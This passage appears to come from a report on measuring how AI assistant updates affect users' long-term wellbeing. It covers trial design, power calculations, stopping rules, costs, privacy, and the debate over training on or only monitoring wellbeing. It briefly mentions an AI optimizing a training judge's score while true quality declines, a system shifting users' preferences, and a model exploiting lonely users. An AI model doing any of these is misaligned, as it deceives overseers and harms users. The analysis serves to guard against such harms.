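| Yearly audit | Sleep recorded by a sensor, and a friend's report | The same organization, from volunteers | Once a year |

The survey organization invites a random sample of users and randomly assigns those who agree. About 12,500 people get the update and 12,500 keep the old version. Another 3,000 keep the old version but are paid to stop using AI assistants in weeks 3 and 4. The organization surveys everyone on the same schedule, including people who have stopped using the product.

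The size of the two main groups follows from the smallest effect the company wants to detect. Here that is 0.05 SD, or about a tenth of a point on a 0–10 scale. The number of people who must complete the survey in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 − r²) / d².

Here d is the effect, 0.05, and r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after the update, for which 0.6 is a plausible value. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires z₂ = 0.84. z₁ depends on how strict each test is. The company tests three outcomes at two times, and six tests at the usual 5% level would raise too many false alarms. Dividing the 5% by six gives z₁ = 2.64, so n is about 6,200. If half of the recruits complete the last survey, each group needs about 12,500 people at the start.

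Besides average life evaluation and loneliness, the company tests the share of people whose life evaluation has fallen by 3 points or more. If the update lowers life evaluation by 3 points for 2% of users, a trial of this size has only about a 30% chance of detecting the fall in the average. But if 5% of people would have had such a fall anyway and the update raises the share to 7%, the trial is almost certain to detect the increase.

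The company publishes its stopping rule before it has any results:

- It withdraws the update if any of the six tests shows significant harm.
- It releases the update to everyone only if the 95% confidence intervals at week 12 also rule out a fall in life evaluation, or a rise in loneliness, of more than 0.05 SD.
- If the training measure improves in two successive releases while life evaluation and loneliness don't, it stops training on that measure until it knows why.

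Under the confidence-interval requirement, the company can't pass by running a trial too small to detect an effect. If the update has no effect, a trial of the planned size has about a 94% chance of meeting the requirement for each measure. The last rule is meant to detect the pattern Yang and colleagues saw in their medical experiment, where the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined while the training judge's score kept rising through step 600. All of these rules work too slowly to protect someone in immediate danger, so the company also needs staff who can act on individual reports of harm within hours.

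### Money, missing answers and privacy

At $5 a survey, three surveys of 28,000 people cost up to $420,000. If the people taking a break get $40 a week, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, that adds $240,000. The total is about 66 cents per user, excluding staff and sensors. Recruiting participants may be harder than paying for the trial. If one user in ten accepts the invitation, the organization must invite 280,000 people, more than a quarter of all users. A start-up with 20,000 users can't run this trial because it would still need 28,000 participants. It would have to combine its users with those of similar products or run a smaller trial that can detect only larger effects.

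Missing answers can easily hide an effect of 0.05 SD. Suppose the update drives away 4 of every 100 people who would otherwise have answered, and their wellbeing is 1 SD below everyone else's. The average of the remaining answers rises by 0.04 SD even though nobody's life has changed. Comparing response rates between the groups gives some warning. The survey organization can also choose a random tenth of the people who didn't answer, call them repeatedly and offer them much more money, then use their answers to estimate what the others would have said.

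The trial delays a release by three months, and its result applies only to the version it tested. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks can't run a full trial each time. It could run the trial only for changes to the training rewards and use small surveys for other updates.

Denton and colleagues point out that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular behaviors of a model, because users have so much else going on in their lives. Random assignment deals with those other influences, but it doesn't show which of an update's many changes made people lonelier, so the engineers may not know how to fix the problem.

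Privacy is a serious objection, since the protocol collects data on loneliness, sleep and friendships. Participation should be voluntary, friends should give their own consent, and the survey organization should give the company only group results. Withholding individual answers also prevents a model from using people's loneliness scores to identify who is easiest to exploit.

### Train on wellbeing, or only monitor it?

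Anderson and colleagues argue that AI providers should go beyond monitoring and offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it or leave the mode. The ordinary assistant would stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarizing.

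One proposal describes three kinds of training signal. The first takes the fewest resources and scores single replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as offering emotional support without endorsing everything the user believes. The second takes more resources and uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by their results, such as whether people later regretted a decision. Companies would ask willing users about these results days or weeks later. They would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them.

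The opposing view is that companies should monitor wellbeing but never train on it. A company that trains on its best measure loses its best way to check whether the training worked. It can replace the measure, but good measures of wellbeing are scarce and often share the same weaknesses. Training also gives a system an incentive to change what people want, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice, who ends up satisfied with a diet that would once have horrified her. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good life. Denton and colleagues favor long-term objectives but acknowledge that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures and that pursuing them raises questions of paternalism. Frey and Stutzer object similarly to governments maximizing a happiness index.

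Anderson and colleagues respond to the worries about noise and privacy by pointing out that companies already train on engagement and quick approval, which also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits the results. They respond to the worry about paternalism by saying that users are free to choose the mode and leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. The history of recommendation algorithms supports their complaint about current targets. Denton and colleagues note that when platforms began to optimize for long-term value, they mostly defined it as users staying on the platform.

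A strict ban on optimizing wellbeing is also hard to keep. A company that monitors loneliness and withdraws every update that raises it is selecting for lower loneliness scores, though weakly. If the company never acts on the results, it has little reason to collect them. So the practical disagreement is about which measures companies should optimize and how hard.

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues supports some training on users' later judgments of specific help they received. No comparable experiment supports training on life evaluation or loneliness, which are the measures a company most needs for checking everything else. For now, it makes more sense to use these two measures only to reject harmful versions of an AI system.

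An opt-in mode for personal advice would be a good place to test this. The company could give the mode immediately to a random half of the people who request it and to the other half 12 weeks later, and have the independent organization survey both groups. Comparing the mode's users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who request it probably differ from people who don't.
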